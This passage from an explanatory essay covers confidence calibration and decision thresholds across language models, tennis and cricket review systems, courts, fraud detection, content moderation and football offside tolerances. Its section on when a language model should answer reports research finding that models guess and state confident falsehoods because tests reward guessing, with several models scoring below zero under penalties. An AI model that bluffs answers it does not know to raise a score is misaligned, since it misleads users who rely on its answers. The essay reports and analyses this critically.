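*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues that measured this difference. A detector based on how much the answers varied had an AUROC of 0.88 for wrong answers that changed between attempts, but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for wrong answers that stayed the same.

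Althoubi's own experiment used two sizes of Qwen3, a language model that can answer with or without first writing out its reasoning. Each version answered every question eight times, across five sets of questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when the model reasoned first. On one set of mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. Reasoning therefore made agreement a weaker sign that an answer was right. But it also reduced the share of problems the model mostly got wrong by a factor of 2.7 on average, and taking the majority answer remained about as useful overall.

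*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers that two models had given a probability of at least 95%. Users most need a warning in these cases, but self-consistency was close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.516. This is partly due to the choice of cases, since a model that is nearly certain of an answer will usually repeat it whether or not it is right.

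Asking a question repeatedly can still help. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) studied a language model that runs on Apple devices and found that its confident mistakes looked just like its correct answers. Of the checks that needed little computation, only asking the same question five times reliably told them apart. This is compatible with the earlier results if more of that model's mistakes varied between attempts. An answer that changes deserves less confidence, but one that stays the same may still be a systematic error.

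Stated percentages are just as uneven. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%, which left little room to distinguish good answers from bad ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small case study of six models, compared stated confidence with correctness answer by answer. The correlation was only 0.12 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini's stated confidence tended to be higher when it was wrong.

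Newer models can do much better on some tasks. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, asked models to name a text's author from the text alone. When Claude Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25% or more, it named the right person 87% of the time. A user who set the threshold at 25% would therefore get mostly correct names, even though 25% sounds low. Users need to test a stated percentage on the same model and kind of task before relying on it.

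### Wrong labels and misleading averages

A calibration check counts how many answers are right, so its result depends on how "right" is defined. A rule-based program produced Bailo's labels, and it never marked exploring, retreating or waiting as correct. When the models played the game, exploring was usually the useful move, so a model could match the labels perfectly and still be confident in poor moves.

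The accuracy of a confidence figure can also depend on how the labels are defined. In tests of whether a person or an AI wrote a text, Desai and colleagues counted human writing as AI prose if a language model had edited it at all, including one set where the edits typically changed only 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial detector, applies an AI label only above a certain amount of editing. A confidence figure of 90% could be well calibrated under one definition and far off under the other.

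Labels can also contain a systematic error. Suppose a company trained a line-calling classifier on the past decisions of human line judges. If the judges tended to call fast, skidding balls out when the balls had just touched the line, the classifier would learn the same error. It might call such balls out with 95% confidence and agree with the judges 95% of the time. Checking it against more of the judges' calls would only confirm the figure. To find the error, the company would need a reference standard (a better measurement or an agreed correct answer), such as high-speed film shot at court level.

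Even with correct labels, confidence figures that are accurate on average can be far off for particular groups. Suppose a benefits agency's software flags 1,000 claims as fraudulent, each with 90% confidence. Of the 500 flagged claims from employees, 490 are fraudulent, compared with 410 of the 500 from self-employed people. Overall, 900 of the 1,000 flags are right, which matches the 90% confidence. But 18% of the flagged self-employed claimants are innocent, compared with 2% of the flagged employees.

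Averaging also makes the offset in the tennis example harder to see. If a device reads 5 mm too far in, balls it measures as 3 mm in are actually in 33% of the time, while balls it measures as 3 mm out are out 96% of the time. The device reports 75% confidence for both. With equal numbers of each, about 65% of the calls are right, which looks like mild overconfidence. Only separate figures for "in" and "out" calls show that nearly all the mistakes are balls called in that were out.

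Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. Across six sets of questions, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. But they were overconfident on hard questions and mostly underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia. On the hardest questions in one set, where they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they gave themselves a 34% chance of being right but were right only about 10% of the time. Subtracting nine points from every confidence figure to correct the average gap would make the figures for easy questions less accurate and leave those for the hardest questions still much too high.

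### The dispute over showing uncertainty

Hawk-Eye shows tennis viewers a ruling and a picture of the ball's mark, but no confidence figure. Collins and Evans want broadcasters to draw an error bar or circle around the ball's position, or show the confidence as a number, so that commentators can explain how doubtful a close call was. They also want every simulated picture to carry a "health warning", possibly required by law, because viewers may mistake a reconstruction for a recording. They note that broadcasters at the 2008 Australian Open did not show an ordinary replay when Hawk-Eye had made the decision, so viewers had nothing to compare the simulation with.

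They argue that sport, as a familiar example, could teach people how uncertain measurements become decisions, and that people come to trust technologies whose makers are open about error. They cite the British government, whose assurances about nuclear processing and the safety of beef, they believe, left people less willing to trust it about vaccines.

Hawkins took the opposite view when their paper appeared. He accepted that no system is free of error, but said that at some point someone has to decide. In a 2024 interview reported by Wisden, he said that most sports would want a definitive "out" or "not out", and that Hawk-Eye aims "to prevent officiating from being the story". He also said that when the system measures a ball as zero millimetres in, tennis graphics show it as one millimetre in so that viewers can see it touching the line. This doesn't change the ruling, but it makes the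 picture look more decisive than the measurement.

Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate*, a page of papers and letters from the dispute, lists a 2012 article in which Collins and Evans argue that cricket uses Hawk-Eye well and tennis uses it badly. It also summarises a 2010 paper in which Collins argues that technology should preserve the justice of decisions, and that justice is not the same as accuracy.

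Even when a definite ruling is needed, an umpire can award the point while the screen shows viewers that the system was 59% confident. Hawkins's practical objection is harder to answer, because a figure of 59% on a decisive point would almost certainly dominate discussion of the match. Collins and Evans expect committed fans to learn to read such figures, since people often reason well with numbers in areas they care about. However, Collins and Evans did not test their graphics on viewers.

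An error bar could also mislead viewers if it covered only random error. They would take 75% as the chance that the ruling was right, even if an offset had reduced the true chance to 33%. Collins and Evans also ask for published reports on how the system was tested and how complete the tests were. Viewers would need those reports to judge whether anyone had looked for an offset on that court.

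## Choosing the threshold

Even when a system's confidence figures are perfectly calibrated, someone must still decide how high the figure has to be before the system acts. If software estimates an 80% probability that a benefits claim is fraudulent, the agency may wrong an honest claimant by stopping the payment, or pay a fraudster by letting it through. The usual way to choose the threshold is to compare the harm each mistake would do.

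### From costs to a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a case really warrants action, *cFP* the cost of a false positive and *cFN* the cost of a false negative. If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *cFP*. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × *cFN*. The general rule, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out for classifiers, is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *cFP* is less than *p* × *cFN*, which rearranges to:

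*p* > *cFP* / (*cFP* + *cFN*)

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. Tennis in effect uses this value, because a ball that Hawk-Eye places exactly on the boundary is as likely to be in as out. If the authorities thought a wrong "out" call was ten times as bad as a missed one, the threshold would be 10/11, or about 0.91. With the 4.5 mm standard deviation used earlier, the system would have to measure a ball about 6 mm out before calling it out, a margin known as a guard band.

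The ratio of ten is the Blackstone ratio from criminal law, which holds that it is better for ten guilty defendants to go free than for a court to convict one innocent person. Some legal scholars use the same formula to interpret standards of proof, the levels of certainty that courts require before finding against someone. The table gives the probabilities suggested in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) and the cost ratio, *p*/(1 − *p*), that each implies.

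| Standard of proof | Typical use | Suggested threshold | Implied cost of a false positive, relative to a false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil cases | 0.5 | 1 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Weighty civil cases, such as committing someone to hospital | 0.75 to 0.8 | 3 to 4 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal cases | 0.95 | 19 |

These numbers are the scholars' interpretation, and some American judges have declined to define reasonable doubt even in words. But the numbers help explain how two courts can reach different verdicts on the same events. In 1995 a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murdering his former wife, and her family later won a civil case against him. Both verdicts make sense if the evidence put the probability that he killed her between the two thresholds.

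### Why a threshold does not fix the results

With a threshold of 0.9, the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions depends on how strong the cases are, so it need not be nine to one. Suppose two courts each try 1,000 defendants, estimate each defendant's probability of guilt accurately, and convict whenever it exceeds 0.9.

In the first court, 900 defendants have a 95% probability of guilt and 100 have a 50% probability. The court can expect to convict 45 innocent people and acquit 50 guilty ones. In the second court, 100 defendants have a 99% probability of guilt and 900 have an 80% probability, so it can expect one wrongful conviction and 720 wrongful acquittals. With a threshold of 0.5, the second court would make 181 mistakes instead of 721, but all of them would be wrongful convictions.

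The two courts knew the probability of guilt, but many systems produce a score that is not a probability, and their suppliers describe a threshold by its detection rate and false positive rate. Suppose a fraud detector flags 95% of fraudulent claims and 1% of honest ones. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, then out of every 10,000 claims it flags 95 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 95 of the 194 flags, about 49%, are correct.

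| Share of claims that are fraudulent | Correct flags per 10,000 claims | Wrong flags per 10,000 claims | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |

The same detector and threshold would therefore meet the ten-to-one standard in an agency where 10% of claims are fraudulent, but fall far short in one where 1% are. To reach 91% in the second agency without missing more fraud, the detector could flag only about one in 1,000 honest claims.

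Courts have made a similar mistake with forensic evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a blood test that 5% of people would match by coincidence. A juror might conclude that a matching defendant is 95% likely to be the source of the blood. If the other evidence put that probability at 1% before the test, the match raises it only to about 17%.

### Checking a threshold on real cases

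An agency can measure the error rate at its chosen threshold by drawing an audit sample, a random selection of past decisions that investigators check against a reference standard. If they find no mistakes, the strength of the result depends on how many decisions they checked.

Suppose the true error rate is 1%. The chance of finding no mistakes in *n* decisions is then 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 299 decisions. A higher error rate would make a clean record even less likely. So 299 decisions without a mistake show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. Here, "95% confidence" means that a system with an error rate of 1% or more would pass this test less than 5% of the time.

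The number of error-free decisions required is roughly three divided by the target error rate, so showing an error rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The test can continue after one mistake, but the 1% target then requires 473 decisions instead of 299.

The agency must fix the threshold before it draws the sample. Otherwise it may choose a threshold that did well on those cases by chance. The same problem arises when a buyer tests several products. If ten suppliers' systems all have an error rate of exactly 1%, and the buyer tests each on a separate sample of 299 cases, the chance that at least one system makes no errors is about 40%.

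The sample must also come from the kind of decision being checked. For example, an agency that wants to know how often it wrongly stops payments has to sample stopped payments, because a sample of all claims would consist mostly of easy, honest ones. Even if investigators find no errors in the sample, they may share a systematic error with the software.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, use checked cases to choose the threshold in the first place. Suppose a benefits agency wants to wrongly stop payment on at most 1% of all the claims it handles. Their method would work as follows:

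1. The agency draws 999 past claims at random, and investigators establish which of them were honest.
2. For each possible threshold, the agency counts how many of the 999 claims the software would have wrongly stopped.
3. It adds one to each count, as if the software were certain to get the next claim wrong, and divides by 1,000.
4. It picks the lowest threshold at which the result is no more than 1%, which allows nine mistakes among the 999 claims.

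More generally, with *n* checked cases, a target *α* and a worst possible loss *B* on any one case, the system uses the least cautious setting that satisfies:

(total loss on the checked cases + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

To see why this works, suppose the agency already knew the truth about the next claim and could choose the threshold using all 1,000 claims. This threshold would be no higher than the actual one, because the agency chose the actual one by assuming the worst about the next claim. With the hypothetical threshold, the software would wrongly stop at most 1% of the 1,000 claims. If the next claim is equally likely to be any of them, the chance that the software would wrongly stop it is also at most 1%. Raising the threshold cannot increase that chance, so the same limit holds for the actual threshold.

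The argument requires the checked cases and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information. Claims from a stable population meet this condition, but claims made after a change in the benefit rules may not. *ReCIRC* (2026) adds that the checked cases must be independent of the data used to build the software, because the software might otherwise do unusually well on them.

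A stricter setting must also never increase the loss on any case. The number of wrongful stops meets this condition because raising the threshold can only reduce it, but the share of stops that are wrongful can rise, since a higher threshold may remove more correct stops than wrongful ones, as in Doku's inversion zones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail almost completely when the condition isn't met. They suggest replacing the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any stricter one, though this works well only if the loss nearly meets the condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof depends on a broader property, stability, which roughly means that adding or removing one case hardly changes the result.

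The agency's target can therefore be less protective than it sounds. The fraud detector described above wrongly flags 99 of every 10,000 claims, or 0.99%. If the agency stopped every flagged payment, it would meet the 1% target even though about half of the stops would be wrong.

The guarantee also holds only on average. By the formula, 99 checked cases without a mistake are enough for a 1% target, whereas an audit needs 299. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the average is taken over both the choice of checked cases and the new case, so an agency with an unlucky set of checked cases may set its threshold too low.

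Angelopoulos and colleagues' experiments show how much the results vary. In one, software had to outline growths called polyps in images of the gut, and the target was to miss no more than 10% of their area on average. For each of 1,000 random splits of the images, the researchers used 1,000 images to choose the setting and the other 781 to test it. The average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, the software missed more than 10% in about 45% of the splits. An agency that needs assurance about its own threshold should therefore also audit it on new cases.

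### When a language model should answer

A language model that can reply "I don't know" also needs a threshold. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models make things up partly because the usual tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They also asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew the date, and it gave three different wrong dates.

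"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding an instruction to each question to answer only if the model's confidence is above a stated level *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *p* therefore earns an average of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points by answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. Testers choose the threshold first and then work out the penalty that makes it the best one to follow, instead of working out the threshold from the penalty.

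A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on 4,326 factual questions with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined to answer more often at higher stated thresholds, but not often enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. A negative score at 0.75 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. A model that is told the threshold can still fail to meet it, because it may be overconfident.

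The scoring changed which methods looked worthwhile. In one method, the model answered twice and declined if the answers differed. This reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the same method raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

### Meta's higher thresholds

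In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that its automated filters would need much higher confidence before taking down a post. In remarks quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called this a trade-off in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but also take down fewer innocent people's posts. In terms of the cost rule, Meta now gave more weight to false positives than before.

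Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, when the company was removing millions of items a day. By the end of March, Meta had halved the number of mistakes in the United States, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. Meta achieved this partly by raising thresholds, but also by switching off systems that made too many mistakes, giving others more information, and requiring several reviews before some removals.

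Meta was also removing fewer posts, and Social Media Today pointed out that less enforcement inevitably produces fewer mistakes. The share of removals that are wrong is a better measure of quality, and it improved much less. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, with more than 90% of removals correct on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). About one removal in ten was still a mistake, which is at the low end of the error rate estimated for December 2024.

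The American and worldwide figures are not strictly comparable, but they could both be true. If the share of wrong removals fell from 15% to 10% while the number of mistakes fell by 75%, total removals must have fallen by more than 60%. Meta also reports that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all posts. That figure is far lower than one in ten only because it divides the same mistakes by every post on the two platforms rather than by removals alone.

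More harmful material did get through, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to about 0.09% in early 2025, which Meta attributed partly to its work on reducing mistakes. It rose again in the next quarter, and Meta named that work as the cause. By the second quarter of 2026 the figure was 0.20–0.21%, but higher thresholds probably explain only part of the overall rise. Meta attributes the 2026 increase to world events, and an earlier one largely to changes in how it trained the reviewers who label its samples.

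Those reviewers also produce the accuracy figures. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that they label samples of removed posts as breaking the rules or not, and that a third reviewer may settle disagreements between two others. This catches individual mistakes, but if all the reviewers learned the same wrong idea of a rule in training, they would agree on the wrong label, and the published figure would not show the error.

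An average of 91% also does not show which users the mistakes affect, and a single threshold can produce different error rates for different groups. In October 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, criticised a series of failures that affected political accounts in the United States and Brazil (IANS, *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors*, 2026).

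### Disagreement about the costs

Critics of the cost rule often object that nobody agrees on the costs. Legal scholars dispute the Blackstone ratio, and Kalai and colleagues accept that it is impractical to base penalties on real harms, which vary with the problem, the application and the users. The costs may also fall on different people. Taxpayers share the loss from a fraudulent claim, but an honest claimant whose payment stops bears the loss alone.

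Every threshold implies a judgment about how bad one kind of error is relative to the other, even if nobody has discussed it. An agency that stops payments when it is at least 80% confident of fraud treats stopping a legitimate payment as four times as bad as letting a fraudulent one through. If the agency publishes this ratio, people can dispute it.

Someone who thinks a false positive is five times as bad as a false negative would set the threshold at 0.83, and someone who thinks it is twenty times as bad would set it at 0.95. They would disagree only about cases with confidence scores between 0.83 and 0.95, and a system with two thresholds could pass those cases to a person.

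Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold openly, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. This is reasonable for a test, because a good model can adjust to any stated threshold. It is less convincing for a benefits agency, where an arbitrary threshold would determine who loses a month's income.

### People who learn the threshold

Once people know what triggers a flag, some will change their behaviour to avoid it. If an agency checks all claims above £1,000, fraudsters will claim £990. Future cases then no longer resemble the ones the agency used to set its threshold, so it can't rely on an old audit or on the guarantee from conformal risk control. In the earlier example with 1% fraud, suppose fraudsters learn enough to cut the detection rate from 95% to 50%. The detector still flags 99 honest claims in every 10,000, but only 50 fraudulent ones, so the share of correct flags drops from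 49% to 34%.

Secrecy may slow this down, but it also makes decisions harder to understand and challenge. *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026) reports that the Oversight Board raised "due process concerns" about how Meta bans accounts. An agency could instead publish its cost ratio and error rates while keeping the details of the score private.

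An agency would still need fresh audit samples to notice when behaviour has changed. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), for instance, extends conformal risk control to cases that are not exchangeable. Such methods can help with gradual change, but an agency cannot calibrate for a trick nobody has tried yet.

### The gatecrasher

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised a deeper objection in 1977. Suppose 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. There were no paper tickets, and no witness can identify who paid. The organisers sue one spectator, chosen at random. The probability that this person did not pay is 50.1%, above the civil threshold of 50%, yet most people think the organisers should lose. If they could win this case, they could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

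A higher threshold doesn't solve the problem. In a variant by the legal scholar Charles Nesson, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, and nobody can tell which one took no part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, but few people would convict one on that basis alone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia reviews several replies. Some scholars would accept the verdicts, arguing that our preference for witnesses over statistics is a prejudice, since eyewitnesses are often wrong. Others argue that thin evidence should make a court lower its estimate, because a party with a good case would normally have more to show. This second reply works when a claimant has failed to look for evidence, but in the rodeo case there is no more evidence to find.

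Christian Dahlman, a legal scholar, argues in another reply that a verdict based only on such statistics gives people no added incentive to obey the law, because it treats those who obeyed it and those who didn't alike. A spectator who paid could be sued just as easily as one who climbed the fence.

Dahlman's reply is the most useful for automated decisions because it distinguishes between scores that may be equally well calibrated. Suppose software gives two claims a 95% probability of fraud, one because the claimant submitted the same invoice twice, and the other because of the claimant's occupation and postcode. Only the first claimant could have avoided the flag by claiming honestly. The agency might reasonably use the second score to decide which claims to investigate, but it should find evidence about what the claimant did before it refuses to pay.

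DNA evidence can be hard to classify because it is also statistical. Some American appeal courts have ruled that a DNA match can be enough to convict even in "cold hit" cases, where police find a suspect by searching a database and may have little other evidence. Scholars disagree about whether these cases resemble the prisoner example. One difference is that a DNA match depends on who left the trace at the scene, whereas the 99 in 100 figure applies equally to the prisoner who took no part.

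## Giving one side the benefit of the doubt

A cricket umpire who is unsure whether the ball would have hit the stumps traditionally rules the batter not out. Umpires rarely give a batter out leg before wicket if he was well forward when the ball hit his pad, because the ball still had some way to travel and its path was hard to judge. Collins and Evans describe this as a systematic error that umpires introduce on purpose. Some batters who should have been out stay in, but fewer are wrongly given out.

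A benefit-of-the-doubt rule is fixed in advance and settles close cases in favour of one side. It has to specify which side and how close a case must be. If officials chose the side in each case, players would have reason to suspect favouritism.

A tie-break also settles close cases, but only when the two sides are exactly level, and it may favour neither, as with a coin toss. Exact ties hardly ever occur in fine measurements, so a rule that covered only ties would change very little. Leniency, by contrast, does not depend on doubt. For example, a lenient police officer may know that a driver was speeding and still let her off with a warning.

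A standard of proof is closer to a benefit-of-the-doubt rule, and the two can have the same effect. An umpire who gives batters out only when he is 90% sure applies a high standard of proof and gives the batter the benefit of the doubt. But a standard of proof sets the required certainty for every case, while a benefit-of-the-doubt rule usually applies to cases near a line that someone drew for other reasons, such as the edge of the stumps or a speed limit.

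### A margin for the person measured

Police can give drivers the benefit of the doubt by fining them only when a speed camera's reading exceeds the limit by a set margin, called a guard band. For example, the limit might be 50 km/h and the camera's standard uncertainty 1.5 km/h, meaning that its random errors have a standard deviation of that size. If police fined every driver whose reading was above 50, a driver doing exactly 50 would have an even chance of a fine. On a bell curve, only 5% of errors are more than 1.645 standard deviations too high, which here is about 2.5 km/h. With a guard band of 2.5 km/h, police would act only on readings above 52.5, and the same driver's chance of a fine would fall to about 5%.

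| True speed | Chance of a fine if police act above 50 km/h | Chance of a fine if police act above 52.5 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 48 km/h | 9% | 0.1% |
| 49 km/h | 25% | 1% |
| 50 km/h | 50% | 5% |
| 51 km/h | 75% | 16% |
| 52.5 km/h | 95% | 50% |
| 55 km/h | over 99.9% | 95% |

With the guard band, a driver doing 52.5 km/h is speeding but avoids a fine half the time. The total number of mistakes can also rise. Among 100 drivers at 49 km/h and 100 at 51, police would make about 50 mistakes without the guard band, half of them wrongful fines. With it, they would make about 85, but only one would be a wrongful fine. By the cost rule, this is worthwhile if a wrongful fine is much worse than a missed one. As with the fraud flags, the 5% chance of a fine at the limit is different from the share of fines that are wrong, because that share depends on how fast people drive.

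Several authorities use margins of this kind. German police deduct 3 km/h from ordinary camera readings of up to 100 km/h before comparing them with the limit. In England and Wales, police have traditionally not prosecuted drivers with less than 40 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath, although the long-standing limit was 35. The World Anti-Doping Agency sets "decision limits" for certain drugs that athletes may use in restricted amounts. For salbutamol, an asthma drug, the threshold is 1,000 nanograms per millilitre of urine, but laboratories report a violation only above 1,200. The agency bases the margin on the largest uncertainty it allows a laboratory, multiplied by 1.645, as in the speed example.

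A better instrument needs a smaller margin. If the camera's standard uncertainty fell to 0.5 km/h, a guard band of 0.8 km/h would protect drivers at the limit just as well, and hardly anyone driving at 52.5 km/h would escape. If police kept the old 2.5 km/h guard band, it would be more like leniency than an allowance for measurement error.

### Five centimetres in football

English football has faced this choice with the offside rule. An attacker is offside if he is nearer the opponents' goal than both the ball and the second-last defender when a teammate plays the ball. In close cases, a video assistant referee (VAR) compares the players' positions on screen. At first, the Premier League told supporters that the protocol of FIFA, the world governing body, allowed no tolerance in these comparisons.

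That changed in the 2021/22 season. Planet Football quotes Mike Riley, then general manager of the referees' body, as saying that officials would still draw thin lines for the attacker and defender, but then lay thicker ones on top and treat any overlap as onside. He said this would spare the "toenails and noses" of the year before. The referees' body estimated that the change could lead to 20 more goals a season, according to *Why was Wirtz's goal given onside through VAR?*.

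In April 2025 the league introduced a system that tracks the players and draws the lines automatically, though the VAR still has to approve the result. Germany, Spain and Italy dropped their tolerance when they adopted such technology, because they considered it more accurate. England kept its tolerance, partly because officials felt it suited the spirit of the game. The Premier League's *Semi-automated offside technology* promised faster decisions but not more accurate ones, and confirmed that the thicker lines would stay. In January 2026 the tolerance was up to 5 cm, according to the football site Goal, while the Champions League judged offside to the millimetre.

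The 5 cm tolerance came under scrutiny that month, when Florian Wirtz scored for Liverpool at Fulham. The assistant referee flagged him offside, but the VAR awarded the goal. The league's review panel supported the decision because of the tight margin and the thicker lines. Gamereactor's *Liverpool's Florian Wirtz scored an offside goal* points out that the goal would not have counted in Spain, Germany or France. It attributes the tolerance to inaccuracies in the technology, which is a different reason from the spirit of the game. A tolerance meant to cover inaccuracy should shrink as the technology improves, while one meant to allow more goals and disallow fewer for tiny margins can stay at 5 cm.

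To many viewers, Wirtz looked more than 5 cm offside. *Why was Wirtz's goal given onside through VAR?* attributes this to the choice of frame. The league has no sensor in the ball, so the system offers the VAR three frames, and he picks the first that shows the passer's foot touching the ball. Some of the league's cameras take 100 frames a second. An attacker gaining on a defender at 8 metres a second moves 8 cm relative to the defender between two such frames, so a viewer who paused one frame later would see the attacker well outside the tolerance.

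The method also has a small systematic error if the system doesn't estimate positions between frames. The first frame that shows contact is always late, by an average of five thousandths of a second, so it puts this attacker about 4 cm too far forward on average and 8 cm at most. The 5 cm tolerance roughly cancels his average error, but an attacker who is standing still has no such error and benefits from the full 5 cm.

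Officials can use different margins for different actions. At the 2026 World Cup, assistant referees got an automatic alert when a player was more than 10 cm offside, compared with 50 cm in 2022, according to TNT Sports' *Updated semi-automated offside technology will be introduced at World Cup* (2026). A wider margin makes sense for an alert that may stop play immediately, because nobody can restore an attack that a wrong flag has ended.

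### When the evidence has no scale

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays benefits for disabilities that military service caused or made worse, and its staff often have to choose between doctors who disagree. By law, they must give the veteran the benefit of the doubt on any material issue when there is an "approximate balance of positive and negative evidence". This policy, which dates back to the years after the Civil War, requires less proof than an ordinary civil case, where claimants have to show that their claim is more likely true than not.

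In *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how closely judges should check the VA's use of this rule. The Court calls the rule a "standard of proof", and in effect it is one, because it lowers the certainty a veteran needs. The reduction may be small. If "approximate balance" covered probabilities from 45% to 55%, the rule would change the outcome only between 45% and 50%, since above 50% the veteran would win anyway. Neither Congress nor the Court has given a numerical range for "approximate balance".

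Joshua Bufkin served in the Air Force for a few months in 2005 and 2006 and later claimed benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). One doctor diagnosed it, another thought he had it but accepted that others might disagree, and two found that he did not meet the criteria. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which makes final decisions for the Department of Veterans Affairs, found one of the opposing reports especially persuasive and noted that the first doctor had not seen Bufkin's military or medical records. It concluded that the evidence was not in balance, so he did not get the benefit of the doubt.

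Bufkin wanted the Veterans Court, which hears appeals from the Board, to judge the balance for itself. The Supreme Court decided, by seven votes to two, that the Veterans Court did not have to. The VA first gives each piece of evidence a weight and then compares the two sides, and the majority held that both steps are mainly factual. The Veterans Court may therefore overturn the result only for clear error, although it can correct the VA without deference if the VA misunderstands what "approximate balance" means.

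Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented. In 2002 Congress had told the Veterans Court to "take due account" of how the VA applied the rule, after veterans' groups complained that the court was too deferential. Jackson argued that the majority gave this instruction no effect. She also thought judges could work out over many cases what counts as an approximate balance, as they have with other legal standards. The majority expected such cases to depend too much on their own facts to offer much guidance.

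The ruling leaves a gap in the protection because a veteran gets the benefit of the doubt only if the VA first agrees that the case is close. If an official gives favourable evidence slightly too little weight in every case, he will find few cases close, and each decision may look reasonable on its own. Review for clear error can catch a gross mistake but is poorly suited to finding a small systematic one.

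### Umpire's call

Under cricket's review system, the on-field umpire's ruling stands when a leg-before decision is close. Software projects the ball's path to the stumps, and a third umpire, who watches on a screen, compares the projection with that ruling.

| Projected path | Result if the umpire ruled "out" | Result if the umpire ruled "not out" |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the stumps | Not out | Not out |
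| Less than half the ball hits the stumps | Out | Not out |
| More than half the ball hits the stumps | Out | Out |

The middle row is "umpire's call". When two balls have identical projected paths, one batter can be out and the other not out because their umpires ruled differently. Wisden reports that Ben Stokes, then England's captain, called for umpire's call to be abolished in 2024 after his teammate Zak Crawley was out this way. "If the ball is hitting the stumps, it is hitting the stumps," he said. His objection is that like cases should get the same ruling. Umpire's call keeps the differences between strict and lenient umpires in the cases where they matter most.

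Collins has defended the rule by arguing that a projected path is only an estimate. Of two balls with the same projection, one may have been going to hit the stumps and the other to miss, so the umpire's opinion is extra evidence. Suppose the software puts the chance of a hit at 60%, and umpires judge 70% of such balls correctly, independently of the software's errors. If the umpire ruled "out", the chance of a hit rises to 78%. If he ruled "not out", it falls to 39%. The umpire's ruling would be more likely right than wrong in either case, even though the projection is the same.

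This defence fails when the software's prediction is nearly certain. If the software puts the chance of a hit at 99%, a "not out" from the same umpire lowers that only to 98%. The defence therefore depends on how often the prediction is uncertain when it shows less than half the ball hitting.

A cricket ball is about 72 mm across, so umpire's call applies to overlaps of up to 36 mm. In 2006, Hawkins gave error limits of 5 mm for most balls and 20 mm for those that hit the batter just after bouncing. If 95% of errors fell within those limits, an overlap of about 8 mm would be enough for 99.9% confidence in a hit for most balls, and about 32 mm for those that had just bounced. At that confidence level, the umpire's call zone is about right for balls that have just bounced but more than four times too wide for the rest.

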